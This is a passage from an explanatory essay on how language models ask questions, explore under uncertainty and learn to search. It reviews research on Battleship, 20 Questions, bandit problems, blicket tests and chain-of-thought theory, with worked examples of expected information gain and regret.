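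Measuring it requires a standard for good questions. Expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty that a question brings, is the usual one. For a yes/no question that always receives a true answer, it depends only on $p$, the chance that the answer is yes. It equals the binary entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is one bit when $p$ is one half and zero when the answer is certain in advance.

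Real answers are sometimes wrong. Suppose the person answering makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. The asker then hears "yes" either because the true answer is yes and there was no mistake, or because it is no and there was one. The chance of this is $p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$, which simplifies to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. Some of the uncertainty about what the asker will hear comes from the mistakes alone and reveals nothing, so it has to be subtracted:

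$$\mathrm{EIG} = H\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p\big) - H(\varepsilon)$$

At an error rate of 0.1, $H(\varepsilon)$ is 0.47. The best yes/no question, one with an even chance of "yes", then brings $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits, about half of what it would bring with perfect answers. If the correct answer has only a 0.1 chance of being "yes", the asker hears "yes" 18 per cent of the time, and the question brings $0.68 - 0.47 = 0.21$ bits.

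### People and models at Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare people with models at a version of the game Battleship. One player, the Captain, has to sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. On each turn the Captain either fires at a square or asks a question, with a limit of 40 shots and 15 questions. The other player, the Spotter, sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no.

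The researchers recruited 42 people online and paired them at random. Each pair played six games, swapping roles, for a total of 126 games on 18 boards. Pairs that asked more questions tended to score higher. Three models then each played 54 games as Captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The researchers assumed an error rate of 0.1, so no question could yield more than 0.53 bits of information. The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and a perfect score is 1.

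| Captain | Bits per question | Questions that gain nothing | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.62 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.24 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.72 |
| Program that never asks | – | – | 0 | 0.61 |

GPT-5 beat the average person with about the same number of questions, which it chose without outside help. The two weaker models used nearly all their questions and got less information from each. Many of their questions were redundant because the answers already followed from the board and the earlier replies. In one game, for example, Llama-4-Scout asked whether there was a ship in row A when it could already have worked out the answer.

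The program in the last row asks no questions. It calculates which square is most likely to hold a ship, given what the shots have revealed, and fires there. It scored as well as people who asked eight questions a game. People evidently asked useful questions but aimed less exactly than a computer can, so beating them at the whole game is weaker evidence of skill at asking questions than the bits of information per question are. The human players were also ordinary online participants with money at stake, and a practised player might do better.

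GPT-5 did well as Captain, but models had more trouble with the Spotter's role of answering questions. Grand and his colleagues collected 931 questions from the human games and had 15 models answer them. People had answered 92.5 per cent correctly, and a few models matched that. But some questions depended on what the players had already said or done, such as whether "it" was longer than three squares. People answered 91.9 per cent of these correctly, while GPT-4o managed 60.4 per cent, down from 72.8 per cent on the simple questions. No model matched people's accuracy on the context-dependent questions, even when it wrote a program to work out the answer, although Claude Sonnet 4 came within two percentage points.

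### Proposing, simulating and selecting

The team then added an outside procedure that helps a model choose its questions. It works as follows.

1. The language model proposes up to ten questions in ordinary words, and the system translates each one into a short program.
2. Separate software simulates many boards that fit what the Captain has seen, each with a weight for how likely it is.
3. The software runs each question's program on all the boards. The weighted share of boards that give "yes" is $p$, and the formula above converts it into bits.
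4. The Captain asks the question with the highest value. After the reply, the software multiplies the weight of every board that agrees with it by 0.9 and of every other board by 0.1.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely boards. One question has the answer "yes" on 50 of them and another on 10. The procedure picks the first because its expected information gain is 0.53 bits, compared with 0.21 for the second. If the Spotter says yes, the 50 boards that agree hold 90 per cent of the total weight. The others keep the remaining 10 per cent in case the Spotter was wrong.

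The software can also use the same boards to choose where to fire, by finding the square that most often holds a ship. To decide whether to ask or fire, it can compare the chance of a hit now with the expected chance after the best question. It reduces the second figure by 5 per cent for the delay, and asks the question if that figure is still higher. Adding these parts to Llama-4-Scout had effects of very different sizes.

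| Added to Llama-4-Scout | Bits per question | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.242 | 0.367 |
| Question selection | 0.469 | 0.393 |
| Shot selection | 0.266 | 0.685 |
| Both | 0.479 | 0.741 |
| Both, and a rule for when to ask | 0.490 | 0.764 |

Question selection raised the information per question by 0.227 bits and almost eliminated redundant questions. The score hardly improved, though, because the model could not use what it learned to choose better shots. Most of the improvement came from having software choose the shots. With the full system, Llama's win rate rose from 8 to 82 per cent against people and from 0 to 67 per cent against GPT-5. Grand and colleagues calculated these rates by comparing games on the same boards, since the players never played each other. The full system cost about 1 per cent as much to run as GPT-5.

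Llama generated ten questions instead of one, and the software kept one of them. On the ladder, this is many samples with selection. Llama's weights and its basic ability to propose questions did not change, so it would be misleading to say that it became better at Battleship than people. The program that never asks reached 0.614 without a language model, so Llama's questions, the selection among them and the rule for when to ask together account for the remaining 0.15. Selection only works if there is a good question to select, and Llama's batches usually contained one close to the best possible. The model could therefore produce good questions but could not reliably identify them.

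GPT-5 gained little from the same help. Its questions improved from 0.470 to 0.499 bits, and its score hardly changed when software chose both its questions and its shots. Grand and his colleagues suspect that it already does something equivalent in its own reasoning, and it did produce about eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o over the same number of games. Internal search seems to be replacing the outside software, though the experiment cannot separate the effects of next-token training from those of reinforcement learning.

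The procedure also depends on software that can generate every legal board, which is easy to write for Battleship. The procedure worked in Guess Who? too, where the player has to identify one of 100 characters with eight questions. Software that selected questions and used the answers raised Llama's success rate from 30 to 72 per cent and GPT-4o's from 62 to 90 per cent. But the full list of characters in that game is known from the start, while a doctor or a programmer usually has no complete list of what might be wrong.

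### When nobody can list the possibilities

In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) have the language model supply the possibilities as well. They tested their method mainly on 20 Questions, in which a player must identify something the other player is thinking of. Suppose the player already knows it is a man born in the twentieth century. The model lists people who fit, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. The system uses the model to check each name against every earlier answer and discards those that conflict. The model then proposes questions, and software estimates what each would reveal.

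The estimate is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the player knew who the person was. In an example from Choudhury et al., the answer to "Is this person European?" has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 once the player knows the name, so the estimate is 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but knowing the name would barely reduce that uncertainty, so the estimate is only 0.01 bits.

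The method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask questions, and never lowered it. The rate at least doubled in more than half of the combinations of model and subject. Prompting alone works badly partly because models as capable as GPT-4o often suggested possibilities that contradicted earlier answers, even with those answers in the prompt, and settled too early on a few possibilities. Both problems got worse as the conversation went on.

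As in Battleship, the weights stay the same and the gain comes from an outside procedure. But Choudhury and colleagues also use the model to generate the possibilities, assess whether they fit and predict the answers, while the software mainly enforces consistency and does the arithmetic. This makes the method usable in more situations but also more fragile. If the model never suggests the right answer, the procedure will choose questions by how well they distinguish between wrong ones. Wason's students had the same difficulty with the numbers 2, 4, 6, because their tests couldn't help much until they thought of a broader rule.

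### How far models are from the best possible questions

A high gain from the next question does not guarantee the shortest route to the answer. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, compared models with a perfect player. They gave each model a table of items, such as animals, with their properties. The model had to find a hidden item by asking for one property at a time, and every reply was true. If $C$ is the set of items still possible, and asking about property $j$ splits it into groups $C_v$, the smallest average number of questions left is

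$$V(C) = \min_j \left(1 + \sum_v \frac{|C_v|}{|C|}\,V(C_v)\right)$$

with $V(C) = 0$ when no question can narrow the set further. A computer can solve this exactly for small tables by starting from the smallest sets.

A programmer trying to find which of eight equally likely causes made a program crash needs three questions if each one halves the set. Testing the causes one at a time takes 4.4 questions on average, an excess of 1.4. Dutta and his co-authors measured this excess for seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with tables of 25 to 300 items. All seven narrowed the set steadily but asked more questions than necessary. The result applies only to unaided models, because they could not use tools or notes outside the conversation. It is consistent with GPT-5's performance at Battleship, where the model beat people but fell short of the maximum of 0.53 bits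 per question. Dutta's study did not include people, who would probably also have asked more questions than necessary.

Outside a game, each question takes up the user's time. Dutta and colleagues derive a rule for when to ask: if $c$ is the burden of a question and $\lambda$ converts that burden into bits, asking is worthwhile when the expected information gain exceeds $\lambda c$. They add that information matters only if it could change what the system does. In one of their experiments, a model had to write product descriptions without knowing whether the user wanted a formal or friendly tone, a short or medium length, and bullet points or a paragraph. An automatic checker tested length and format but ignored tone, so asking about tone gained one bit of information but did not improve the score. A policy that favoured the other two questions raised the pass rate from 4 per cent to 38 per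 cent on 24 tasks, while roughly doubling the number of tokens. Here too, a separate program chose the questions and the language model only wrote the text.

### Letting a model fetch its own context

The cold-start argument concerns a messier task, where the model has to search for context among documents of uneven quality. Huang, Kuncoro and colleagues (2026) studied such a system in *Context Training with Active Information Seeking*. One copy of a model attempts tasks using a store of notes. Another reads the results and edits the notes, and can search Wikipedia or browse the web for material to add. The weights never change, so despite the word "training" in the title, the system learns only by improving the notes.

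Simply adding the search tools could make results worse. In one experiment translating English into Chokwe, a Bantu language, quality fell steeply after an edit of about 200 tokens. The system kept adding and removing notes for more than a hundred further steps, but quality did not recover. With Buginese, an Indonesian language, it repeatedly deleted dictionary entries and put them back, and never settled on a better approach such as collecting more translated sentences. This is close to what the commenter on Howard's interview predicted. The model could find information but could not judge its value well enough, and its early mistakes persisted.

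The researchers fixed this by keeping several versions of the notes at once. At each step the system makes different edits to every version, tests the results on examples with known answers, and keeps the best few. The best version from the previous step always remains a candidate, so the system can discard a bad edit. With this change, searching the web consistently improved results in translation, health questions, programming and difficult academic questions. Notes written for one model also helped other models.

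A system can get past the cold start if it has a reliable way to determine which context helped. Huang and colleagues used examples with known answers. A user with a single unusual problem has none, so the commenter supplied the judgement personally. The alternative is to train the model's weights so that it judges context better by itself. Choudhury and his co-authors expect such training to complement their method, but they worked on deployment because data about what a particular user will want is rarely available in advance.

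## Exploring by trial: uncertain rewards and hidden causes

In Battleship a player can ask a question before firing, but in many situations the only way to learn about an option is to choose it and accept the result. Someone who has found a decent café in a new town can keep going there or try another, which may be better or worse.

Researchers study this choice with bandit problems, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A player has several options with unknown average pay-offs and picks one in each round. Only the chosen option reveals a pay-off. Choosing the option with the best record so far is exploitation, and choosing another in order to learn about it is exploration. If the best option pays $\mu^*$ on average and the player's choice in round $t$ pays $\mu_{a_t}$, the cost of imperfect choices over $T$ rounds is the regret:

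$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

### How a greedy player gets stuck

Suppose button A pays £1 60 per cent of the time and button B pays £1 40 per cent of the time. A greedy player presses each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average payout. There is a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A pays nothing on its first press and B pays. A's average is then zero, and B's can never fall to zero because B has already paid once. The player therefore never presses A again, and earns about £20 less over the next 100 rounds than someone who presses only A. Pressing each button more times at the start makes this less likely, but Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* that it can happen after any number of initial presses.

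In random exploration, the player avoids the trap by sometimes choosing a button that doesn't look best, regardless of how much they know about it. In directed exploration, the player favours buttons they know little about. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) does this by adding a bonus of $\sqrt{C/n}$ to the average of a button pressed $n$ times. With $C = 1$, A scores $0 + 1 = 1$ after the unlucky start and B scores $1 + 1 = 2$. As the player keeps pressing B, its average settles near 0.4 and its bonus shrinks. Once B's score drops below 1, the player goes back to A.

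People use a mixture of the two. To estimate the mixture, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, fit a formula for the probability of choosing option $k$:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\beta (Q_k + \phi S_k)}}{\sum_i e^{\beta (Q_i + \phi S_i)}}$$

Here $Q_k$ is the player's estimate of the option's average pay-off and $S_k$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. A low $\beta$ makes choices more random. The player seeks out uncertain options if $\phi$ is positive and avoids them if it is negative. With $\phi = 0.5$, an option estimated at 48 with an uncertainty of 10 is worth 53 to the player, while one estimated at 50 with an uncertainty of 2 is worth 51. The full formula also has a term for the habit of repeating the last choice.

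### Losing count, or not looking

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023, mainly on a problem with five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. With the plainest prompt, in more than 60 per cent of its 500-round games, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a handful of times. When some other prompts asked for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, GPT-4 could make the opposite mistake and press all the buttons about equally often until the end.

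Only GPT-4 explored adequately, and only with one prompt, which combined a hint about exploring, an instruction to reason in writing, and a summary, computed by outside software, of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward from each. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran 40 games of 200 rounds with this prompt and 40 with a raw list of past rounds in place of the summary. In 12 per cent of the games with the raw list, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half, compared with 3 per cent with the summary. The difference is weak evidence because it amounts to about five games against one. The median reward was higher with the raw list, though the median barely reflects the few games in which the model got stuck.

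A summary of past results may help because the model otherwise loses track of them. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested this separately by giving models a finished record and asking which of five buttons had the highest average reward so far. This requires no exploration, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the record was long or the averages were close. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. So the 2024 failures were partly due to losing track of results, which newer models no longer do on this simple problem.

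Tracking rewards is still hard for models when the best choice depends on the situation, so a list of averages is not enough. In one puzzle, the model had to choose an action in a room whose contents changed, after seeing the rewards each action had produced in earlier rooms. GPT-5.2 (December 2025), the newest model in these bandit studies, did worse than linear regression, a simple statistical method that was right only about 70 per cent of the time.

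In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of fairly small models from 2024, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. With written reasoning, the two larger models tried an average of 6.5 out of ten buttons in 50 rounds, and hardly any new ones after the first ten rounds. Without it, all three models tried only about 2.5. But when the researchers had every button tried once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as UCB. It could use the results once it had them, so its main problem was a failure to explore rather than poor tracking.

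The largest model also failed to explore even when it had worked out that it should. Schmied and colleagues told it to write out the UCB method, calculate every button's score, and then choose. Its calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it chose that button only 21 per cent of the time, and usually chose the best-scoring button among those it had already tried (58 per cent, or 64 per cent according to the paper's introduction). The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. The reasoning models that expressed doubt about an unanswerable question and then answered it anyway had a similar problem.

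When one button appeared many times in the record, the smallest model chose it 96 per cent of the time, even if it had given low rewards. The largest model did so 14 per cent of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this copying comes from pre-training.

The team used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on the pay-offs that followed their own written reasoning, and both then had lower regret. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the smallest model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised that share from 50 to 70 per cent, so training on the pay-offs alone had left it exploring less than it could. The team did not train the largest model, so these results do not show whether reinforcement learning would close the gap measured there.

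Imitation worked better. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 32,000 games played by UCB, and its regret came close to UCB's. The fine-tuning used ordinary next-token prediction, so a model can learn to explore through that kind of training when the text contains good exploration.

### When the pay-offs drift

Zhang and colleagues compared models with people on the same bandit problems, using human data from earlier experiments. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and three models that reason before answering (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1). All six date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

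The simpler problem had two options with fixed average pay-offs and lasted ten rounds. The 45 people chose the option that looked better 89 per cent of the time, the models did so between 84 and 96 per cent of the time, and both groups had low regret. Models that wrote out their reasoning generally explored less randomly and in a more directed way. With its reasoning set to high, o3-mini explored in a more directed way than people.

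Thirty-one other people played 300 rounds with four options whose average pay-offs slowly changed. Old estimates become unreliable in this task, so a good player has to keep checking options that used to pay poorly. People had the lowest regret, below both the models and UCB, which assumes fixed pay-offs. Reasoning brought the models much closer to people, especially Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. But the models whose reasoning Zhang and colleagues could adjust showed almost no directed exploration, even with reasoning. Models tended to exploit most heavily around round 50, as UCB did. The researchers think the models committed too early because they treated the pay-offs as fixed.

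The models had every past choice and reward in their prompts, while people had to remember them, so people did not do better because they had a better record. They may still have used what they remembered more effectively. The fitted formula assumes that each player updates its estimates correctly after every round. A model that misread a list of 200 results would therefore appear to choose at random, so the study cannot fully separate poor exploration from poor tracking of past results.

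### Too many combinations to try

In the computer game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them in pairs to make new elements, up to a total of 720. Water and fire make steam, for example. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, so players have to guess which are promising, unlike in a bandit task with four options, where they can try them all.

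*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared models with records from 29,493 human players. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average, GPT-4o found 35, and two Llama 3.1 models found 25 and 9. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from December 2024, found 177. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human average.

To explain the differences, the researchers estimated how far each player favoured elements it had rarely used and how far it favoured elements likely to open up further combinations. They call the second quality empowerment. For a pair of elements it is

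$$E(A,B) = P(\text{the pair works}) \times \sum_i P(\text{it makes } i)\, E_i$$

where $E_i$ reflects what a player could go on to make with element $i$. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one, so making a human is far more useful. People and o1 took empowerment into account, but GPT-4o and the Llama models mostly just tried elements they had used less.

Pan and colleagues looked for the cause inside the larger Llama model, which processes its input through successive layers. The signals that best predicted the model's choice and its uncertainty about each element appeared in the first two layers, while the signal for empowerment was strongest in layer 72. The researchers conclude that the model "thinks too fast", settling on a choice before it has assessed where that choice could lead.

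This reading goes further than the evidence. A model produces its output only after the last layer, so a signal in layer 72 can still affect the choice. When the researchers switched off the empowerment signal, the model relied on empowerment even less, so the signal had been having some effect. Switching off the uncertainty signal made most of the model's moves invalid, so that test revealed little. Pan and colleagues themselves say the underlying cause is unclear, and they did not examine o1's internal workings. o1's score also calls for some caution because lists of working combinations are easy to find online. GPT-4o was probably trained on such lists too, but o1 had more chance to recall them while reasoning.

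In this game too, keeping better track of past attempts did not mean choosing new ones as well as people did. The weaker models often repeated combinations already listed as failures in their own record. DeepSeek-R1 did so less often, but more of its new combinations failed than people's did.

A model's general knowledge can help when there are too many options to try. Harris and Slivkins asked models to suggest a short list of films for a user or titles for a research paper. A standard bandit algorithm then decided how often to try each suggestion, so the models only had to propose good ones. Their lists worked far better than lists made without a language model.

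### Causes that only work together

Sometimes a player is looking for an explanation instead of a reward. Gopnik's team took its block machine from the blicket test, in which the objects that set off the machine are called blickets. Under an "or" rule, one blicket is enough to set it off, and under an "and" rule, it takes two at once.

Suppose that two of four objects are blickets and the rule could be either "or" or "and". Six pairs of objects and two rules make 12 possible explanations. Someone who tests the objects one at a time will find both blickets if the rule is "or". If it is "and", the machine stays off all four times, and all six pairs remain possible. A person's expectations also affect which first test looks best, so a wrong assumption can make a less informative test look better. Someone sure the rule is "or" expects to gain 1 bit of information from testing one object and 0.65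 bits from testing two together. Someone who thinks both rules are equally likely expects to gain 0.81 bits from testing one object and 1 bit from testing two together.

Adults tend to assume an "or" rule, while preschoolers readily accept an "and" rule when the evidence supports it. Experiments in 2025 let language models choose their own tests. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the models showed the same bias as adults, reliably finding "or" rules but failing on "and" rules. A sampling procedure reduced this bias considerably by drawing many possible explanations from the model and explicitly ruling out candidates, much like the system that listed candidates in 20 Questions. The model could evidently produce "and" explanations, even if it didn't normally give them enough weight.

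*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) complicates the comparison with adults, because the adults in the earlier studies only watched someone else's tests. When adults could test any combination and stop when they were satisfied, the results suggested that they could understand "and" rules and that watching had held them back. The language models in the same study did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests. They also did worse on "and" rules than the best human explorers, a harder standard than the average person.

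With only a few objects, there are few results to track, so losing count is a less likely explanation here than in a 300-round bandit. The models may have chosen uninformative tests or drawn the wrong conclusions from good ones. An experimenter can tell which by scoring the tests separately from the final answer. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) does this with larger versions of the blicket test, in which a model alternates between guessing and testing for 45 turns. It measures the ratio of tests that do not fit the model's current guess to tests that do, because Wason's students went wrong by testing mostly cases that fitted their own guesses.

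### Exploring without a reward

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes AutumnBench, a set of tests without pay-offs. It consists of 43 small grid worlds, where coloured objects move and interact according to hidden rules. The player, either a person or a model, first explores a world for as long as they like, without being scored. They can return the world to its starting state at any time, so they can run controlled experiments by repeating the same steps with one change and comparing what happens.

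Players then take a test in an altered version of the world. In one type of test they fill in hidden parts of a picture, in another they detect when the rules have changed, and in the third they plan a series of moves that reaches a target. Each world has all three types, making 129 tasks in total. Players know in advance which type is coming but not the details, so they have to learn how the world works in general. A player who had only memorised a successful series of moves would do badly.

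Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five frontier models, and people did substantially better. Exploring earned no rewards, so a preference for immediate rewards cannot explain the gap. The researchers attribute it to differences in how people and models explore and in how they revise their beliefs after surprising results. The test score alone does not show how much each difference matters. Researchers could investigate this by giving a model the full record of a person's exploration and then setting it the same test. If its score rose to the human level, its own exploration was at fault, and if not, it had trouble learning from what it saw. They would also need to check whether format affects the results, because people saw the worlds as graphics in a web browser, while the benchmark presents them to AI systems as text.

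## Whether next-token training can teach a model to search

Schmied and colleagues trained a small model by next-token prediction on records of a good algorithm playing a simple bandit problem, and the model learned to explore. It is less clear how far this result extends, because most text records what people concluded and leaves out the dead ends. A model trained on such text might produce what look like the results of a search without being able to search.

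One argument suggests that next-token prediction is no obstacle in principle. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A perfect next-token predictor would reproduce whatever process produced the texts, even if that process was a search. But *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that this only shows that such a predictor exists. A real model may lack the computing power to match it, or training may fail to find it.

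### What a model can compute by writing

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass every token through the same fixed number of layers. This limits what a transformer can work out before it writes anything. Suppose it is given a map of one-way streets and has to say whether any route leads from one place to another. Larger maps can have longer routes, but the number of layers stays the same. Earlier work proved that no transformer can solve this problem for maps of every size if it has to answer at once, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

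Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains by writing intermediate steps. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of yes/no problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens, and $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about that many steps. They prove that

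$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The left half holds because a transformer can use each written token to record one step of the Turing machine. The right half holds because an ordinary program can simulate the transformer. If $t(n)$ is a polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, the two halves together mean that transformers can solve exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of an efficient computation.

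What a transformer can solve depends heavily on how many tokens it writes. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length $n$, the transformer still cannot solve the street-map problem. A number proportional to $n^2$ is enough, but for an input of 1,000 tokens that could mean writing about a million. The left half of the result also assumes a slightly modified transformer with an idealised way of attending to earlier tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026), a review of this theory, gives the same general picture and adds that a transformer with no limit on its written steps can simulate any Turing machine.

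### Learning a procedure from its steps

Such a theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Similarly, every problem in EsoLang-Bench has a solution in Brainfuck, but models given only the documentation found almost none of these solutions.

Malach (2023) showed in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that next-token training can teach even linear models to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, provided that the training texts spell out the intermediate steps. Linear models are much simpler than transformers and score each possible next token with a weighted sum over the earlier tokens.

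The steps help because they turn one hard problem into many easy ones. Suppose each example is a row of zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of ones fall in certain hidden positions. A learner that sees only rows and answers gets almost no guidance, because a guess that gets even one position wrong predicts the answer no better than chance. With standard methods, the number of training steps needed can grow exponentially with the length of the row. But if each example also shows the running result after every position, the learner can identify the hidden positions one by one, because the result changes only when a 1 appears in one of them.

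Malach trained a simple network on multiplications of four-digit numbers with the steps written out. The network had no attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that lets it look back selectively at earlier tokens. It got 96.9 per cent of answers exactly right on pairs of numbers it had not seen. GPT-4 got 5.3 per cent right at the time.

The theorem assumes that someone has already run the search procedure and written down its steps. It shows that next-token training can teach a model any efficient search method from such records, but leaves open whether a model could learn to search from texts that contain only solutions.

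### Training on searches that go wrong

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of text directly using the game Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, a player can add 74 and 24 to get 98, add 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtract 80 from 98. They trained one model on 500,000 short solutions like this one.

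The other model trained on 500,000 written-out searches, which the team generated with 12 simple search methods. One search, for a way to make 18, starts with subtractions such as 74 − 44 = 30. It soon reaches the pair 30 and 12 but explores four other branches before returning to that pair and finding that 30 − 12 = 18. Only 57 per cent of the searches ended in a solution. Both models had 250 million weights, started from scratch, and learned only by next-token prediction.

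On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51 per cent of the problems and the model trained on solutions solved 26 per cent, even though the first model had seen far fewer correct answers. Its searches did not closely follow any one of the 12 methods. The model did slightly worse than the average of those methods, but they used a program for the arithmetic, which the model had to do itself.

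The search model could try many combinations for each problem, while the other model wrote a single solution, so some of the gap may come from the extra attempts. But the search model also had to keep track of its attempts and recognise when it had reached the target, and it had learned to do both from text alone.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search model further, either on its own successful searches or by reinforcement learning. This raised its accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models also solved about 4 per cent of a set of problems that none of the 12 methods they had learned from could solve. Those methods were deliberately limited, however. Four numbers allow at most 1,152 sequences of operations, so a simple exhaustive search could check them all almost instantly and find every solution the models found.

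Longer searches could exceed the 4,096 tokens the model could handle at a time. With five starting numbers, a search could take 60,000 tokens. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that Gandhi's team kept the searches short by using rules of thumb, which reduced performance somewhat.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

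In Countdown, the player has all the information from the start. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether studying records of other people's experiments is enough for a system to also learn how to get missing information (*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, 2023).

The first task had five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. These connections changed in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the rest. It was then told which variable to maximise, and used what it had found to choose the best action. A transformer learned to predict the expert's actions, much as a language model learns to predict tokens, but took no actions itself during training.

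The researchers removed from the training data every episode in which D affected E, even indirectly, then tested the system on episodes in which D was the main influence on E. To raise E, the system had to discover a connection it had never seen in training. It did so and earned nearly the best possible reward. It also matched the expert's choices more closely than several simpler rules did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of the goal variable.

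A second version had ten variables and a signal indicating which five mattered. The system learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that set of five had not appeared in training. It was applying a method to new sets of variables, though the method was simple and the signal had already identified which variables to test.

The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights and no training beyond next-token prediction. In a text game, the model had to change objects and see what happened to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. The four example games in the prompt covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could still identify the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It chose its actions from a list, and the researchers had picked examples that worked well for the two familiar features.

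The results depend on training records that include experiments and their outcomes, and on the system being able to run its own experiments when it is tested. Observing the variables was not enough. The networks of causes were also small and contained no loops. Within these limits, the results weaken Gopnik's contrast between passing on knowledge and finding out what is true, because people can write down and pass on a method for finding out.

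### Whether errors pile up

The best-known argument against next-token prediction concerns what happens when a model writes a long answer. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who had studied convex hulls, has argued in lectures that errors compound. If a model has a probability $\varepsilon$ of error at each token, then the probability that $n$ tokens are all correct is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

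If a model has a 1 per cent chance of getting each token wrong, it will get 100 tokens in a row right 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 in a row right about once in 23,000 attempts. A long search would then almost certainly fail.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if every token has the same, independent chance of being wrong. In practice, errors may cluster in difficult texts. If a model got every token wrong in 1 per cent of texts and none wrong in the rest, its average error rate would still be 1 per cent, but 99 per cent of its texts would be perfect.

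The formula also treats every error as permanent. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each token but, once off track, has a 10 per cent chance of getting back at each further token. As it writes more, its chance of being on track levels off at $0.10/(0.10 + 0.01)$, or about 91 per cent. Many errors also do no lasting harm. The searches by Gandhi and colleagues' model averaged about two arithmetic mistakes each, but a mistake on one branch does not matter if another branch leads to the target.

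LeCun's argument is strongest for tasks that have a single correct sequence and no opportunity to check it. Liang and colleagues' bound on chains of steps likewise adds up the errors of single steps, but it is an upper limit on the total error, so it does not show that long chains must fail. To correct its mistakes, a model has to notice them, and it has few chances to learn this from texts that contain only finished answers.

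### A path that ordinary training fails to find

The compounding argument assumes that a model predicts each token well when all the earlier tokens are correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan object that training can fail to achieve even this, and they built a simple task where it does.

In one task, a hub has several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes. In an example with two arms, the hub is node 7. One arm runs 7, 12, 30, 4 and the other runs 7, 25, 9, 18. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the hub and a goal. If the goal is 18, the model must write the path 7, 25, 9, 18. The only difficult choice is the first step, to 12 or to 25. The easiest way to make it is to start at the goal and work backwards, because only one connection leads into each node.

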